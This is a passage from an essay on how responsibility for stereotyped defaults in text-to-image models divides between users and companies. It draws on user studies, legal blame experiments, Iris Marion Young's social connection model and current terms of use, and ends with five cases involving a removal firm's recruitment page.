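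The people who know most about a bad default are often the people it misrepresents. If they also get a tool for changing it, they meet both of the transfer argument's conditions for responsibility better than anyone else outside the company. The argument then implies that they are among the people most responsible for the result, which is an awkward conclusion.

### "A non-choice is a choice"

There is still a good case for holding users responsible in many situations. An American student of machine learning and physics in De Simone and colleagues' study thought that people, not machines, should make these choices. He added, "A non-choice is a choice." A user who has seen that every mover is a man, and could change this in a few seconds, makes a decision by leaving the pictures as they are and can't blame the software for it.

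His remark fits that situation well, but it is a poor fit for someone who never learned of the default. He seems to have seen the difference, because he also said that developers should put such tools more "upfront", so that people would be aware of what they want to represent.

Users also know things the company doesn't. The owner of the removal firm knows the page is for recruitment, who works for her and who is likely to read it. The same twelve pictures of men might be harmless in a private joke for the staff but off-putting to women thinking of applying. Since the company can't know the purpose of every picture, it makes sense for the user, who does, to answer for whether the picture suits it.

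*Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of research on responsible AI, proposes a similar division. Developers would answer for transparency and for aligning their models, and users for how they operate the systems and what they spread. For text-to-image models, this would make developers responsible for the default output and users for the images they publish. The survey calls this a "Symmetric Responsibility Model". The name is slightly misleading because the two sides have very unequal control, but the division gives each side a task it can do.

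### Misuse and cosmetic diversity

Ten participants in De Simone and colleagues' study believed that editing could empower minorities by representing them better, and two doubted whether users should have such tools at all. One of the two was the Indian student who had applied parity to Grammy-winning rappers, hoping to inspire people. He worried that someone with a very low opinion of a minority could use the controls to make demeaning pictures of its members.

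The developers considered this when they designed the tool. Its relative option only moves between the model's default and parity, so in principle nobody can use it to make a set less balanced than it already was. The absolute option has no such limit, because the developers wanted people to be able to express their own views. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could also use their program to enforce "exclusionary preferences", and their formula for concentrated targets includes the case in which one group gets every picture.

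A rule about target distributions probably could not prevent misuse. A set that is 100% Black women might illustrate a support group, and a set that is 100% white men might accurately show a 1950s board of directors. Either set could also be used in a campaign of mockery. The harm depends on what else the images show and what the user does with them, and the program may have no information about either.

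The other doubter, an artist from Pakistan, was more worried about pictures that look good, because a brand could use the tool to make its advertising look diverse without hiring anybody different. De Simone and colleagues address this worry in their discussion, describing users who easily generate "fair" images without contributing to the diversity of their community or of the technology.

Suppose the removal firm employs twelve men, and its owner asks the tool for a picture of six women and six men for the recruitment page. The picture might encourage the first woman to apply, but it might also mislead her about the workplace. The tool has worked as intended, and the owner is responsible for a false impression that the model's stereotyped default wouldn't have given. An honest caption or a photograph of the real staff would help.

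Adding a slider can also be a cosmetic fix, if an AI company then treats complaints about its defaults as settled. De Simone and colleagues reject that use of their work. They write that such tools are "not substitutes" for models that represent broad perspectives, and suggest developing the two together, using the gaps that users find to choose new training pictures. They also doubt that any model, or any set of models, will ever cover every culture and every person's point of view, so they expect people to still need tools even if the models improve. Nizam and Davis likewise see their method as a complement to better training and governance, since it can't remove a model's underlying biases.

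### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Sharing blame doesn't usually reduce it the way sharing a debt does. If two people owe 100 dollars between them and one pays 60, the other has to pay only 40. But if two people together push a stranger's car into a river, each can be fully to blame.

Even the law doesn't always divide liability in proportion to fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an injury worth $100,000, for which a jury finds the victim 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another defendant 98%. In places with "joint and several liability", the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from the defendant who was 1% at fault. The total payment is fixed, but one defendant's large share of the fault doesn't reduce what the other can be made to pay.

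The idea that responsibility transfers to the user is tempting partly because of what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find any one of them who is responsible for the outcome. An image default is an extreme example, since web authors, raters, dataset builders and product teams have all contributed to it. The user is easier to identify because her name is on the leaflet.

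The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if she had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A steering tool could easily put the user in this position, because it makes her the last person to work on the picture, whether or not her edit could have fixed it.

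The mock jurors give some evidence of how blame moves. They first divided it between the victim, the user, the company that offered the system and the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and had them divide the blame again among the other three. One juror began with

victim 10%, company 40%, user 35%, AI system 15%

and ended with

victim 25%, company 30%, user 45%

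When the juror reassigned the AI system's share, the company's share fell and the user's rose, even though the juror had learned nothing new about what either had done. Giving the AI system's share to the company would have brought the company to 55%. Scaling up the three remaining shares in proportion would have given the company 47% and the user 41%.

Jurors had blamed the AI system in 97 of the usable answers. In 48 of these, the user took on some of the blame that would have gone to the company if it had answered for its own system. Proportional scaling explains most of those cases, and by that stricter test the user gained blame in 16 of 95 answers. (The researchers left out two answers that had put all the blame on the AI system.)

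The experiment suggests that if a process requires people to divide blame, an AI system's share won't necessarily go to its maker. It can't show that people think of blame as a fixed sum, because the form required the shares to add up to 100%. The cases also involved things like a faked kidnapping and deleted business data, not how a picture represents people.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), an article on authorship, discusses an asymmetry that Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues described in 2023, in which people who use generative AI take full responsibility for the result but have to share the credit with the system. This is less unfair than it sounds, because credit normally requires skill or effort, while carelessness is enough for blame. If the prompt "a mover" happens to produce a varied set of images, the owner of the firm has done nothing to earn praise, but she does deserve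 blame if it produces a demeaning picture and she publishes it without looking.

When OpenAI announced in 2022 that DALL-E 2's pictures had become more diverse, it was taking credit for a default. A company that takes credit when its defaults improve can't reasonably deny responsibility when they are bad.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together. She called this the "social connection model" and contrasted it with the liability model, in which people look for a culprit, and finding one tends to clear everyone else. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules, yet together they sustain conditions that few of them would defend. Young argued that how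 much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

This fits image defaults fairly well, because they can arise without anyone intending them. The company has by far the most power. Users whom the default fits have a privilege they may not have noticed, and they could at least support other people's complaints. Young thought the victims of an injustice also share responsibility for ending it, partly because they have the strongest interest in doing so. She had collective pressure in mind, rather than thousands of people each correcting their own pictures. The Kenyan organisation that built a library of photographs of blind people at work and school comes closer to her idea.

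A weakness of her model is that when everyone shares a duty, no one may carry it out. It therefore helps to assign specific tasks to particular parties. Measuring defaults and publishing the results, for example, would fall to the company, because only it can do this at full scale.

### What do the terms of use assign to users?

Companies already assign responsibility in their contracts, mostly in their own favour. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, users are "responsible for Content", meaning both their input and the output. They must judge whether the output is accurate and appropriate before using or sharing it. The terms include a warning that output may be offensive and may not accurately reflect real people or places. Users rely on the output at their "sole risk", and where the law allows, OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or a year's payments,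 whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same sentence about responsibility for content.

Midjourney's terms, in force since 27 May 2026, go a little further. They make customers "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using a picture and require them, as far as the law permits, to cover the company's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of it. OpenAI's terms for individuals require only businesses and organisations to cover such costs.

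The evidence for Google is slightly older. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms that six services, including Gemini and ChatGPT, presented to European consumers on 6 November 2025. Four annotators worked in pairs, and each pair answered 59 questions about one set of terms. One annotator, who had experience with legal terms, helped settle disagreements. The paper found that all six sets of terms made the user solely responsible for the output and that the provider accepted no liability for it. None of them explained how a user could control what the model produced.

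They call these responsibilities unworkable. A company picks the training data, configures the model and combines the user's prompt with a hidden system prompt. The user can only change her input, which doesn't guarantee the output she wants. They recommend that companies state in the contract how much control consumers really have over the output.

Some of the rules also make it harder for users to discover a model's defaults. An auditor like Balestri finds a default by requesting hundreds of pictures from the same prompt. Midjourney forbids customers to generate pictures with automated tools, and OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid automated extraction of output. An expert can still run an audit through OpenAI's developer service, which has separate terms, but an ordinary user would have to request the pictures by hand.

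These contracts divide legal risk between two parties, but they don't settle the moral question. Only one party wrote the terms, and Pandit and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely read such terms. The people in the pictures, or those who resemble them, haven't agreed to anything. The clauses also deal mainly with issues such as illegal content and copyright. A page on which every mover is a man wouldn't normally break these rules, so the only relevant clause is the general one that leaves the user to decide what is appropriate.

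### Five cases

The owner of the removal firm can help to show where this leaves us.

In the first case, she types "a mover", gets a man, and puts the picture on her recruitment page. One picture gives her no reason to suspect a default, so she isn't to blame for the model's tendency to draw men. She might have thought about who would see themselves in the page, but that would be just as true if she had bought a photograph. The company that made the model can measure the default, so it has the duty to look for it and correct it.

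Suppose she makes twelve pictures, notices that all of them show men, and uses them anyway because she is in a hurry. She knew about the pattern and could easily have tried to change it, so she is responsible for the page. Whether she did anything wrong depends on what the page is for. If it introduces her present crew, all of whom are men, the pictures are accurate in that respect. If it invites applications, she has probably discouraged some women to save a few minutes. What she knew and did doesn't affect what the next user gets from the same prompt, so the company is still just as responsible for the default.

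In the third case, she asks for a woman several times, uses whatever controls the product has, and still gets men. She isn't to blame for the model's failure, but she still has to decide what to publish. She could photograph an employee, show only the van or try another product. If these are easy to do, saying that the software gave her no choice is a poor excuse, though it's a better one if she needs the poster by tomorrow morning and has no other pictures. The company should at least have the product warn users when a picture contradicts the prompt.

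The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that being unable to do otherwise doesn't excuse someone who would have done the same thing anyway. So if the owner wanted only men and never tried to get anyone else, she can't defend herself by pointing out that the tool would have failed to draw a woman.

In the fourth case, a harmful edit, the owner sets the target to 100% white men to discourage other people from applying. She intends this effect, so she is to blame, and she would not be excused even if the company shared some of the blame for ignoring reports of such use. The company can't block all targets of 100%, since many users have good reasons for them, but it can make rules against discriminatory use and act on complaints. Her guilt doesn't excuse it from doing so.

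Finally, suppose she wants a picture of a family moving into a flat in Cairo, and a language model adds pyramids to her prompt before it reaches the image generator, much as happened in the rewritten prompts that Urman and colleagues collected. She never sees the new text. The company chose to have prompts rewritten, so it is responsible for what the rewriting adds. But she can see the pyramids, and she is responsible for publishing them if she does, as she would be with a stock photograph. A rewrite that made the family younger or richer would be much harder to spot in a single picture, and she could hardly be at fault for missing it. If the product showed her the rewritten prompt and let her edit it, she would share responsibility for whatever she left in, but the company would still be responsible for suggesting it.
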